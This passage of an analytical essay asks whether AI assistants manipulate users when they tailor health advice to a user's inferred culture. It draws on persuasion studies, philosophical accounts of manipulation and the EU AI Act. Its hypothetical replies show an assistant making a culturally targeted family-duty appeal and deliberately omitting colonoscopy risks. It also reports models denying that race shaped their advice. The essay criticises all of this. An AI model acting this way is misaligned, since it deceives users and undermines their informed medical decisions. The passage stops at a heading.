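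Lu (2025), in *Generative AI for vaccine misbelief correction*, had 1,435 Americans each read an unrelated message, a good generic correction of false beliefs about vaccines, or an AI-written correction aimed at either extraverts or people with pseudoscientific beliefs. The message for extraverts reduced false beliefs about as much as the generic one. The message for people with pseudoscientific beliefs did not work, and it sometimes strengthened negative attitudes among those who held such beliefs strongly. The generic correction came from a real-world source, so it differed from the AI-written ones in authorship as well as tailoring. Still, the backfire suggests that a message tailored to someone's beliefs can do harm even when it reaches the intended reader.

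### Five days of personalized advice

Most of these studies measured the effect of a single message or conversation, but people may use an assistant every day. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. The chatbot remembered earlier conversations for one group, had profiles based on a long questionnaire for another, and had no personal information for the third.

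All three groups felt closer to the chatbot over time and found it more useful. Personalization did not affect either trend. After the first day, people with a personalized chatbot were less willing to take its advice. The chatbot with memory had no earlier conversations to draw on yet, so its instructions to personalize may have made people less receptive. The gap later narrowed, especially for the group with questionnaire profiles.

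Memory may have had subtler effects. The number of personal details people revealed grew faster in the memory group, although that group did not report sharing more than the others. In a final task, the memory group also accepted slightly more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions for new uses of a household object, but no more of its impossible ones. Both findings come from exploratory analyses and may be due to chance. If the first is real, an assistant that remembers what users tell it could lead them to reveal more, giving it more to remember and more information from which to infer their culture.

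The chatbots gave advice without trying to persuade people of a particular view. The study therefore shows how people respond to personalized advice over time, but not how much an assistant that tried to persuade them could change their views.

### Does a small average effect remove the worry?

Even a small gain matters to a national screening programme. If personalization raised uptake by 0.43 percentage points, about 8,200 more of the people Scotland invited would be screened. Matz and colleagues point out that personalization costs almost nothing once a system is running.

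Repeated contact could make the effect larger. In the British study, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Suppose each conversation adds *e* points through personalization and a share *r* of the gain survives until the next one. After many conversations, the total approaches:

e / (1 − r)

With *e* at 0.43 and *r* at 0.4, monthly conversations would add up to about 0.7 points. If the effect faded at a steady rate, weekly conversations would add up to about two points. No study has tested this, and both estimates depend on later appeals working as well as the first.

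An average can also hide large effects on a few people. A gain of 0.43 points could mean that everyone moves by that amount, or that one person in twenty moves by 8.6 points and nobody else moves. In the bowel screening trial, the chatbot had more effect on people with little trust in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but this was the effect of the chatbot as a whole, not of its tailoring. Argyle and colleagues found no clear sign that customization worked better on people with particular starting opinions, but they did not look for other kinds of vulnerability, such as loneliness or fear of illness.

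Manipulation may also be wrong when it has no effect. Suppose the user who receives Reply 4 already knows that a colonoscopy can tear the bowel, and decides against the test anyway. The omission changed nothing, but the assistant still tried to influence the decision by withholding a fact the user would want. Whether this wrongs the user depends on how one defines manipulation, which an experiment can't settle.

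The small gains also weaken the case for using personal information to persuade. An assistant that never appeals to a user's inferred culture would probably lose little persuasive power.

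## What would make the influence manipulative

Replies 1 and 2 in the screening example are acceptable under every major philosophical definition of manipulation, provided that the assistant chose their content to inform the user. Reply 3, which adds an appeal to family duty because the assistant has guessed the user's background, is manipulative under some definitions but not others. Reply 4, which leaves out the risks of colonoscopy, is manipulative under most of them. The European Union's ban on manipulative AI is much narrower than these definitions, mainly because it applies only where significant harm results or is likely.

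Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. Most people would approve of an interrogator manipulating a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. So even if Reply 3 is manipulative, we need a further argument to show that the assistant shouldn't send it.

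### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, quotes their explanation that people are not consciously aware of a hidden influence, and could not easily become aware of it if they tried to understand what was affecting their decision. If the person sees through the influence, the manipulator has only attempted manipulation.

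This definition separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are both open because an argument or a threat only works if the person notices it. It also explains why manipulation seems to threaten people's control over their own lives, since they can't examine and reject an influence they don't know about.

The standard counterexample to the claim that manipulation must be hidden is an open guilt trip. In a case that Klenk takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a holiday in New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous and spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. Janice feels guilty and cancels. She may know exactly what her father is doing, but it still seems manipulative.

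Klenk also objects that this definition makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. If a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, then by this definition the salesman hasn't manipulated that buyer, even if the same line worked on the previous customer. Policymakers who accepted the definition might try to make the public more alert instead of restraining the salesmen.

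Whether Reply 3 is manipulative depends on what has to be hidden for influence to count as manipulation. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, lists three possibilities: the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism and the way the influence was produced. The user can see that the assistant is encouraging a test and appealing to their concern for their family, but can't see that the appeal is based on a guess about their background. Asking the assistant might not reveal this, since the models that Kantharuban and colleagues tested usually denied that a user's race had influenced their recommendations. Reply 3 is therefore manipulative if hiding the basis for the appeal is enough, but not if the appeal itself has to be hidden.

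Alan Strudler's narrower formula, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, covers influence that works only because the person is unaware of how it works. If the appeal would lose its effect once the assistant added, "I mentioned your family because I guessed your background from your name," then it depended on concealment. Disclosure of this kind put off Black participants in experiments by Derricks and Earl but made no measurable difference in those by Matz and colleagues.

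Reply 4 is a clearer case because users can't easily notice a sentence that is missing.

### Trickery

On the trickery account, as Noggle defined it in 1996, manipulation is any attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it is focused on something that matters less to the choice. Barnhill's 2014 version adds that the person falls short in ways that typically don't serve their interests, or probably don't in the situation at hand.

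On this account, lying and subtler tricks both work by producing faulty states of mind. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, for example, Iago gives Othello false beliefs and also stirs up suspicion and jealousy that the facts don't support.

Nagging is a problem for the account, because a teenager who nags for a new phone until a parent gives in hasn't misled anybody. Noggle replied in 2025 that this kind of pressure makes people act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. That would put nagging in the same category as deception, but it assumes that people who give in to pressure always think they are choosing badly, when a parent may sensibly decide that buying the phone is worth it to end the nagging.

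Reply 3 could be a trick in several ways. The assistant tells the user "Your family relies on you" without knowing whether they have a family, and the statement is false if nobody relies on them. If somebody does, concern for that person is fitting, but the line could still cause more guilt than delaying a routine test by a month deserves. The line may also distract the user from their question, which was whether the test can wait until after the fast. Family duty is a reason to be tested at some point, but it has little to do with whether a month's delay is safe.

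Philosophers also disagree about whose ideals count. *Interpersonal Manipulation* explains that on Noggle's original account, they are the ideals the manipulator holds for the other person, just as lying means saying what you yourself believe to be false. This account is hard to apply to software, which may have no ideals. Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, ask whether the belief or emotion is objectively faulty, a test that also works for software.

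Reply 4 is manipulative on the trickery account if the system leaves out the risks to make the user think the procedure is safer than it is. The fact that a colonoscopy might save the user's life doesn't make the reply exempt under Barnhill's extra condition, because ignorance of a procedure's risks doesn't typically serve a patient's interests. Reply 3 is more likely to be exempt, because a little unnecessary guilt that leads someone to a useful test may do them no harm.

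### Pressure

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion, as pressure that moves people without convincing them but falls short of coercing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes their example of a doctor who makes clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best choice, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Refusing would have been awkward, but not overwhelmingly difficult.

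The account works well for open tactics that involve no falsehood, such as sulking, nagging and peer pressure, but badly for pure misdirection. When Iago plants a handkerchief for Othello to find, he manipulates Othello without pressuring him. Most philosophers who write about pressure therefore claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

Reply 3 puts very little pressure on the user. The assistant makes its appeal once, and the user can ignore it without offending anyone. The pressure would be greater if the assistant repeated the appeal whenever the user hesitated, or tried to shame them. Klenk (2024) imagines a digital health assistant that looks at a user's purchases and tells them, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal".

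In 1992, Michael Kligman and Charles Culver proposed a version that comes closer to Reply 3. In their view, an influencer becomes manipulative when they stop trying to convince someone in good faith and instead press on the parts of that person's motivation they presume to be manipulable. A system that guesses a user's culture to find out what will move them does something similar, although a single sentence may be too weak to count as pressing.

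Reply 4 puts no more pressure on the user than Reply 3 does, so the pressure account does not explain what is wrong with leaving out the risks.

### Indifference to reasons

Under Klenk's definition, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals any reasons the person may have for doing so. Klenk first called this disregard carelessness but later changed the word to indifference, because a manipulator may plan very carefully and be indifferent only to revealing reasons.

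On this account, secret tricks and open guilt trips are both manipulative because the manipulator uses whatever works. Whether influence is manipulative depends on what the influencer does, not on whether the victim notices.

But the definition may be too broad. Parents often get young children to do things without revealing any reasons, because the children are too young to understand them. Klenk accepts that this is manipulation and suspects it is often permissible. Dressing up for a job interview may also fit the definition, though few people would call it manipulative. If so much harmless behaviour counts, calling Reply 3 manipulative is a weaker criticism than it sounds. Klenk (2024) also worries that all generative AI might count, which would make the definition useless for telling good systems from bad ones.

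Under this definition, whether a reply is manipulative depends on why the system includes or omits something. The system includes the family appeal because it expects people of a certain background to respond to it, so Reply 3 is manipulative even if family duty is an excellent reason for this user to be tested. Reply 4 is manipulative too, because the system leaves out the risks to avoid putting the user off. Even Reply 2, with the same wording, would be manipulative if the system discussed the fast only because doing so raised attendance.

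Nobody can identify indifference from the text, so Klenk (2024) suggests comparing what the system wrote with what it would have written if it had aimed to reveal reasons to this user. In the screening example, a system with that aim might send Reply 2 and ask whether the user would like to consider anyone else in the decision, whereas Reply 3 assumes the answer.

### Interference with a person's reasons

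Many philosophers think that manipulation bypasses or undermines a person's ability to reason. Gorin (2014) argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that it needn't do either. In one of his examples, a presidential candidate who is very sceptical about God quotes Scripture to win religious voters. He relies on their ability to reason, because he needs them to conclude that he is like them.

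In another example, a candidate called Green cares only about global warming, an issue that won't win her the election. She adopts the most popular policy on every other issue, argues for these policies persuasively and wins. Suppose the popular policies are also the right ones. Her voters then have good reasons to support her and act on those reasons, but Gorin thinks she has still manipulated them, because she chose her arguments only for their effect and not because the reasons were good. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes his 2018 definition of manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons".

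Massimo Renzo's 2025 definition, which the encyclopedia also quotes, focuses on the effect on the person being manipulated. The manipulator intentionally interferes with that person's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons. As a result, the person either fails to do what they have reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. This helps explain why manipulation can feel like a violation, since the manipulator turns the victim's own ability to reason against them.

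Both definitions need an account of which reasons count. A person's reasons could be whatever would benefit them, whatever follows from their present beliefs, or whatever they would accept after reflection. According to the encyclopedia, such definitions are hard to evaluate until someone settles this. The case of Green also seems to be a counterexample to Renzo's definition, because her voters do the right thing for the right reason.

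By Gorin's definition, Reply 3 is manipulative because the system chose the family appeal for its effect. The appeal partly resembles the candidate's use of Scripture. Both use a value because the audience is thought to hold it, but the assistant doesn't pretend to have a family of its own.

By Renzo's definition, whether the appeal is manipulative depends on the user. If they already see their health as part of caring for their family, the appeal reminds them of one of their own reasons. If they have considered and rejected that idea but take the test out of guilt, they do something sensible for the wrong reason, which would be manipulation if someone intended it. Reply 4 is manipulative by both definitions because it is designed to make it harder for the user to weigh the reasons for and against a colonoscopy.

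### Where the accounts divide

The table assumes that the assistant wrote Replies 1 and 2 to inform the user.

| Account of manipulation | Replies 1 and 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, if a hidden guess is enough | Yes |
| Trickery | No | Only if it misleads or causes undue guilt | Yes |
| Pressure | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Indifference (Klenk) | No | Yes | Yes |
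| Failure to track reasons (Gorin) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Interference with reasons (Renzo) | No | Only if the value isn't the user's own | Yes |

Some philosophers doubt that any single definition will work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that influences are more or less manipulative depending on how many typical features they have. These include a lack of transparency, the use of psychological vulnerabilities and unwanted effects on the person. On this view, Reply 3 is a borderline case and Reply 4 is closer to a clear one.

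### Is family duty a reason or a lever?

Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers". As Gorin points out, a good reason can be a very effective lever. So even if family duty is a reason for this user, the assistant may have mentioned it only because it was likely to work.

Family duty is probably a reason for many users. A user's death would be a disaster for any children or elderly parents who depend on them, whatever their culture. An assistant that raised family duty because it applied would mention it to anyone with dependants. The assistant in Reply 3 mentions it to users with a certain kind of name or dialect, including those who live alone. This suggests that it is using family duty to influence these users, whether or not the reason applies to them.

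The best defence of the assistant is that culture is evidence of what people value. A friend who knows you grew up in a close family might bring up your parents for the same reason, and few would call that manipulative. But the friend knows you, while the assistant has only a weak clue and could easily ask. An assistant meant to help users act on their own reasons would have reason to check its guess even if checking didn't raise uptake, unlike one meant only to raise uptake.

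A correct guess would change some of the verdicts. On Renzo's account, Reply 3 is acceptable if the user does hold the value, and on the trickery account, a correct guess makes a false belief or undue guilt less likely. It makes no difference on Klenk's or Gorin's account, because the assistant would have sent the same line to someone it didn't fit. A correct guess is also just as hidden as a wrong one.

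### Does it matter that the test is good for the user?

Few philosophers accept that manipulating someone for their own good is never wrong, which would follow if manipulation were wrong only because it harms people. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. He seems justified, but it would have been better to help her in some other way. Renzo's explanation is that Irving promotes Tonya's goal without treating her as someone who is free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

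A benefit can therefore outweigh the wrong of manipulation, but it is a poor excuse when there is a better way to get the same benefit. In the screening example, Reply 2 is a better way. It gives the user all the information they need, and the trial in Rotterdam suggests that leaving out the cultural appeal would reduce the number of tests only slightly, if at all.

Gorin describes a case in which manipulation may not be wrong at all. A doctor frames a choice so that a severely depressed patient makes the decision that fits her own considered judgement. Gorin defends the doctor partly because depression has left the patient unable to respond properly to reasons. That defence doesn't apply to someone who asks a sensible question about when to take a test.

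People can also see manipulation where there is none. The encyclopedia cites Sarah Skwire's warning about experts who assume that poorer people must have been manipulated because they make choices the experts consider irrational. Similarly, a user who is moved by an appeal to family has not necessarily been manipulated.

### Can software without intentions manipulate?

Some of these definitions, such as Renzo's, require an intention, and it is unclear whether AI systems have intentions. But even people may manipulate without clearly intending to. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how one gets them to. Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan makes them feel guilty without consciously meaning to, and her behaviour still seems manipulative.

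Software can reach a similar result by trial and error. Klenk (2024) gives the example of a tool that tests several versions of a web page and automatically keeps the one that sells most. The winning page may be deceptive even though nobody planned it. On Klenk's account, the system functions manipulatively if the page is designed as it is because it sells, and not because it shows customers a reason to buy. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, also holds that technology can manipulate people whether or not it has intentions.

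Reply 3 could have come about in two ways. The developer may have rewarded the system for raising uptake, and the system learned that family appeals work on users with certain names. In that case, the appeal exists because it works, and the developer is responsible for not checking how the system got its results. Alternatively, the system may have picked up an association between those names and family duty from its training text, without being rewarded for persuading anyone. The reply would then certainly be stereotyping, but it would be less clearly manipulation.

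Users can't tell these histories apart, but developers can check what they rewarded. Training generative AI to influence people was still a possible future use when Klenk wrote in 2024, but Hackenburg and colleagues have since done it in their study of political persuasion.

### If some framing is unavoidable

Defenders of nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without forcing them) argue that it can't be manipulative to choose one presentation over another, since every presentation pushes people in some direction. A surgeon, for example, has to describe an operation somehow, and some evidence suggests that more patients choose it if they hear that 90% survive than if they hear that 10% die. Even a surgeon who gives both figures has to put one first.

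The Stanford Encyclopedia responds with an example. Jones is on his way to a job interview, on a subway train so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. He notices a rival for the same job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. Jones was bound to bump into someone, but that doesn't excuse what he did to his rival.

Jones, unlike the surgeon, is malicious. But even if he meant well and bumped a stranger off the train at a station with a free cancer screening clinic, where the stranger might benefit, he would still have no business doing it.

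Gorin gives a medical example with a less admirable motive. A doctor has decided not to give a 90-year-old patient an expensive treatment. He knows she wants every treatment that might help, and he doesn't want to upset her by refusing. So he tells her that 10% of patients who receive the treatment die, rather than that 90% survive, and she turns it down. The figure is correct, and he had to present it in some way, but Gorin still thinks he manipulated her because he chose the version that would lead her to the decision he wanted.

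The argument is partly right. A message isn't manipulative merely because it has a frame, or because another frame would have led to a different decision. Reply 1 isn't manipulative just because it reflects its writer's assumptions about what matters, as any reply would. When a choice of frame is unavoidable, whether it is manipulative depends on the reason for it. For example, an assistant could say that one in four people with a positive home test don't attend the colonoscopy, or that three in four do. It could reasonably choose whichever version people understand better, or give both. But if it guessed each user's culture and picked the version most likely to get that user to attend, it would be doing what Gorin's doctor did.

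The argument is no defense of Reply 3 or Reply 4, because their objectionable features were avoidable. Reply 2 mentions the risks and answers the question without the family appeal.

### The ban in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans two kinds of harmful influence, and both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) reproduces the wording of the relevant parts, Article 5(1)(a) and (b). Under point (a), an AI practice is illegal only if it has all of these elements:

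- Technique: the system uses subliminal techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
- Distortion of behaviour: the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting what people do. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- Significant harm: this causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

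Point (b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. For the ban to apply, the system must also materially distort behaviour and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm. Point (b) doesn't mention informed decisions or any particular technique.

The European Commission released guidelines on these bans in February 2025 and dated the final version 29 July. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the last word on what the Act means (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). The distortion has to go beyond "lawful persuasion" (Inside Privacy, *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*), which Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes as transparent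 and respectful of people's autonomy. Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, according to EPR, a European network of disability services.

Lawyers disagree about whether the company behind the system must intend harm. Privacy World reads the guidelines as requiring an intention to cause significant harm, which might make it legal to manipulate users for their own benefit. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* concludes that a harmful effect is enough, even without intention. The Act's wording supports Arthur Cox on distortion and harm, since it covers systems with the "objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour and only requires harm to be reasonably likely. But the word "purposefully" in point (a) suggests that someone must have meant to use a manipulative technique, unless the technique is subliminal or deceptive.

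Point (b) doesn't list culture as a protected vulnerability, and Inside Privacy reports that the guidelines keep to the three it does list. However, Recital 29 in the Act's preamble cites ethnic and religious minorities as examples of people whose social or economic situation may make them easier to exploit. A recital helps courts interpret a law but isn't itself a rule. A system that exploited the isolation of a religious minority might therefore fall under point (b), but simply adapting a message to someone's religion would not, because that doesn't exploit a vulnerability.

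The guidelines also cover some uses that affect health. The law firm Wiggin mentions chatbots that exploit people's vulnerabilities to get them to adopt unhealthy habits or do dangerous things. ICT&health's *First EU AI Act guidelines* adds systems that manipulate patients' medical decisions in ways that could harm them. But under Recital 29, the bans should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy or physical rehabilitation, that follows medical standards. That probably wouldn't cover a general assistant answering a question about screening, because it isn't treating anyone.

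### Why most cultural tailoring is legal

Reply 3 would almost certainly be legal even if Klenk and Gorin are right to call such influence manipulative. One sentence about family is unlikely to impair anyone's ability to make an informed decision when the rest of the reply gives the facts. It may not change the decision either, because cultural appeals seem to add little. If it does, the user takes a home test that involves no physical risk.

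Reply 4 comes closer to violating the ban. Leaving out the risks impairs the user's ability to make an informed decision about a colonoscopy, and a torn bowel is a serious physical harm. But such tears are rare, so a court would probably struggle to find that the omission was reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

Cultural tailoring could break the law if it led people to make dangerous choices. Suppose a company sells a herbal remedy, and its assistant guesses that a cancer patient is religious. It falsely tells the patient that their faith requires the remedy instead of chemotherapy, and the patient stops treatment. This case has every element in point (a): a deceptive technique, a decision the patient would not otherwise have made, and grave harm.

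The harm requirement fits poorly with the bans' purpose, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes as protecting people's ability to make autonomous decisions. Manipulation can damage this ability even when it improves someone's health. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) criticises the Act on similar grounds, arguing that a model which adapts its answers to a user's inferred expectations can give a distorted picture without any false statements, and that the bans very probably don't cover this.

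However, a ban without a harm requirement would force courts to choose between definitions of manipulation that philosophers still dispute. If they chose a broad one such as Klenk's, the ban could cover much ordinary advertising and many public health campaigns. It makes sense for the law to ban only the worst cases, but that means a developer can't treat legality as proof that an assistant respects its users' decisions.

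## Choosing which true facts to stress

Every sentence in Reply 4 of the screening example is true, but the assistant leaves out the risks of colonoscopy because it expects them to deter this user. This is selective emphasis, which means stressing or omitting true facts to lead the listener to a chosen conclusion. Every answer leaves something out, so selection isn't wrong in itself. It becomes wrong when an assistant appears to give balanced advice but picks its facts for their effect on the user's decision.

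### Breakey's five conditions

*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) describes an imagined discussion about abortion between Bob and Anna, who is strongly pro-choice. Anna leaves out some facts about fetal development that would make Bob doubt her position, because she thinks he would be mistaken to doubt it on that basis. Breakey calls this rational manipulation. Anna gives Bob only reasons she considers sound, but she secretly controls which ones he hears.

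Breakey sets five conditions, and Reply 4 arguably meets all of them:

1. The persuader aims to convince the listener of something. In Reply 4, the aim is to convince the user to take the test and attend any follow-up.
2. The persuader believes it is true and justified. Software may not believe anything, but its developers probably do think that people should be screened.
3. The persuader knows a true fact that the listener might take as important evidence against it. Here that fact is the risk of complications.
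4. The persuader deliberately leaves the fact out, for fear that it will lead the listener to the wrong conclusion. The assistant omits the risk because of its predicted effect.
5. The listener has no compelling reason to expect such omissions. Whether this is true of the user depends on what people expect from an AI assistant.

Reply 4 is harder to excuse than Anna's silence. Anna thinks the facts she hides don't support the conclusion Bob would draw. But the risk of a torn bowel is a real reason against having a colonoscopy, even if the benefits are greater, so the assistant is withholding something that should count in the decision.

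Failing one of the conditions would not help the assistant either. Suppose it belongs to a clinic that earns money from each colonoscopy and doesn't care whether patients need one. Its argument then fails the second condition, but Breakey does not treat every argument that falls outside the definition as acceptable, and this one seems worse than an argument that meets every condition.

A persuader can put some facts first without suppressing the others. If time is limited, they can concentrate on the points they consider most important, and they needn't repeat what they know the listener already knows. Limited time is no longer an excuse in a long or repeated discussion, and hiding a fact in the small print still counts as suppression. An assistant can rarely claim that it lacked space, since stating the missing risk would take one sentence. Reply 3 mentions the risk, so its appeal to family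 duty is not rational manipulation, although Breakey accepts that framing can be wrong for other reasons.

Breakey thinks rational manipulation is wrong because it disrespects the listener's consent, ability to reason and right to run their own life. It also works only if the listener doesn't know about it, so an assistant could hardly tell a user that it left out a risk because people like them are put off by it.

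The words "people like you" may add a further wrong. Breakey draws on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of epistemic injustice, in which prejudice against a person's group leads others to discount that person's ability to know and reason. If an assistant hides the risk only from users it takes to be South Asian, it treats them as less able than others to weigh a small danger.

A defender of Reply 4 could say that the user will hear about the risk later anyway. As Brown (2024) notes in *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, British law requires doctors to tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in their position would consider significant. The user is therefore less likely to have a colonoscopy without knowing the risk. But they may have made up their mind before a doctor tells them, and may then wonder what else the assistant left out.

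### Adviser or advocate?

Breakey finds it harder to accuse someone of manipulation when the listener knows they are hearing only one side. People expect politicians and salespeople to argue for their own side, so they can look elsewhere for the other. Judges also tell jurors that the rules exclude some kinds of evidence. Doctors are an ambiguous case, because they may try to persuade a patient to accept a treatment but must also obtain informed consent.

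The companies behind the best-known AI assistants present them as advisers. OpenAI publishes a description of how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it says that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, the Spec also prohibits steering users by selectively emphasising or omitting key perspectives, which comes close to describing Reply 4. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also commits to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue.

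In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its model Claude to be helpful without being deceptive. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by thezvi, lists "non-manipulative" among the constitution's honesty norms and quotes its argument that people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them.

These documents describe what the companies intend, which may differ from what their models do, and most users have probably never read them. But a general assistant also sounds like an adviser. It answers in a measured tone and often mentions drawbacks, so a user has little reason to suspect that it is campaigning for screening. The screening example therefore meets the fifth condition. It might not if a screening charity ran the assistant and openly said that its purpose was to get more people tested.

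People may accept some direction from an adviser. In *The perceived ethical appropriateness of messaging on breast cancer screening cessation*, most older women thought it was ethically appropriate for doctors to share messages meant to reduce unnecessary breast screening. They thought messages were less appropriate when the recommendation to stop was stronger. This suggests that people distinguish between advice and pressure even when the speaker is a doctor, but it doesn't show what they expect of software.

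### Brown's argument against "sneaky" persuasion

Public health campaigns raise the same problem of expectations. Brown thinks that research on biased reasoning and on the social causes of illness has made communicators less interested in informing people and more interested in changing their behaviour directly. The argument against much of the resulting material has four steps:

1. Persuasion is directional, meaning that the persuader wants a particular result and selects reasons that favour it.
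2. Much public health communication about risk looks informative but is directional.
3. This breaks the norms of cooperative communication.
4. It is therefore wrong.

Brown contrasts directional persuasion with information provision. Someone who informs also has to select facts, but they choose those the recipient would consider relevant given the recipient's own values, and they aim for a full and accurate understanding. They can still make a recommendation. Brown's definition of persuasion is rather narrow, because a person can set out both sides fairly and then argue for one. The objection to sneakiness doesn't apply to someone who does that openly.

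Brown cites several studies, including Brown's own work with Micheal de Barra, to show that health communication often misleads. Health messages often leave out how small a benefit is or how uncertain the evidence is. Some recommend cancer screening by quoting the total number of people who die of the disease, but readers can't tell from that number how much screening would reduce their own risk.

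Some health messages describe benefits as relative risks and harms as absolute risks. In Brown's example, a drug reduces the risk of a heart attack by 25% and carries a 0.1% risk of liver injury. If 4 in 1,000 people would have a heart attack without the drug, it prevents one heart attack and causes one liver injury per 1,000 people, although 25% sounds far larger than 0.1%. The studies show such practices are common, but Brown doesn't estimate what share of all health communication is misleading.

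The argument that misleading messages break norms relies on relevance theory, Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's account of communication. Listeners assume that a speaker is telling them what is relevant, and they use this assumption to work out what the speaker means. If someone asks whether you are going for a picnic and you reply that it's pouring with rain, they will understand that you aren't. Listeners can also draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. In a case Brown borrows, a doctor praises assistive technologies at length to Craig, his patient, but says little about their downsides, so Craig will naturally conclude that there are none worth worrying about.

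A user could draw the same conclusion from Reply 4. It describes the colonoscopy and the preparation in some detail but leaves out the risk. Although its sentences are true, the user may come to believe, falsely, that the procedure has no risk worth mentioning.

Brown admits that some people may already expect health campaigns to be one-sided, which would make one-sidedness less wrong, and that nobody knows how many do. When expectations are unclear, Brown thinks the communicator should be balanced. A used-car salesman who is surprisingly frank does less harm than a friend who hides a fault. The same reasoning applies to AI assistants, because some users will trust them as they would a doctor, whatever others expect.

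### When persuasion may be justified

Rossi and Yudell (2012), in *The use of persuasion in public health communication*, conclude that persuasion is sometimes ethically problematic but needn't be problematic in itself. Their disagreement with Brown is partly about what "persuasion" means. Brown notes that writers who defend persuasion usually define it as giving people reasons without manipulating or coercing them. Defending persuasion in that sense doesn't commit anyone to defending Reply 4. Brown also doesn't say that persuasion is generally impermissible.

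Oxman, Fretheim and colleagues (2022), in *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies*, propose that before trying to persuade people, health authorities should be confident that the advantages outweigh the disadvantages and that most well-informed people would agree with the justification for persuading them. Persuasion is easier to justify when the evidence is certain, the risk is large and the behaviour affects others. For the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, the benefits so clearly outweigh the harms that there may be little difference between informing parents and persuading them. For breast screening, the balance is unclear for some women, so a leaflet written to raise attendance will differ a lot from one written to help them decide.

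The test might well support encouraging people to take a bowel test, but it doesn't support Reply 4, because Oxman and colleagues also say that persuasive messages must not distort the evidence. They consider it manipulative to withhold information about a serious, well-documented side effect of a vaccine to direct people's choices, even if the benefits are far greater.

Applying the test to one user is also a problem, because that user may reject a justification that "most well-informed people" would accept. They may, for example, care more about avoiding invasive procedures. A campaign has to rely on what most people would accept, but an assistant can inform the person it is talking to and find out what they think.

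Oxman and colleagues make a good case for not telling everyone everything, since many people just want a clear message they can act on. They recommend putting the main message first and making the details easy to find. An assistant could mention a small risk of bleeding or a torn bowel and offer to explain how often these happen. If it only offered "more information", users wouldn't know there was a risk to ask about.

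Another defence of persuasion concerns what it is up against. Wilkinson, in *Can Manipulative Health Campaigns Be Justified?*, describes a Californian advertisement in which a glamorous man's cigarette wilts as a beautiful woman approaches, while a voiceover links smoking to impotence. The advertisement plays on male fears and exaggerates how likely impotence is. But tobacco companies had spent years portraying smoking as manly and sexy. Wilkinson argues that manipulation is less objectionable when it counters other manipulation, for either of two reasons:

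- It may cancel the original influence, for example by making people realise that there is another side to the story. They then gain autonomy.
- It may replace one manipulation with another. People are no freer than before, but they are healthier.

The second reason is weaker. Wilkinson accepts it only if the campaign uses methods no worse than its opponents' and the gain in health is worth what people give up. Freeing people from manipulation altogether would be better if that were possible.

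Neither reason helps Reply 4. Wilkinson gives the example of a breast screening campaign that appeals to family and maternal guilt and presents the evidence selectively. It couldn't be defended as counter-manipulation because, as far as Wilkinson knows, no one has successfully manipulated women out of screening. An assistant also has less need for counter-manipulation than an advertiser. If a user has seen a false claim that a vaccine causes infertility, the assistant can ask where they saw it, explain why it is wrong and answer their questions.

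### Whose interests the advice should serve

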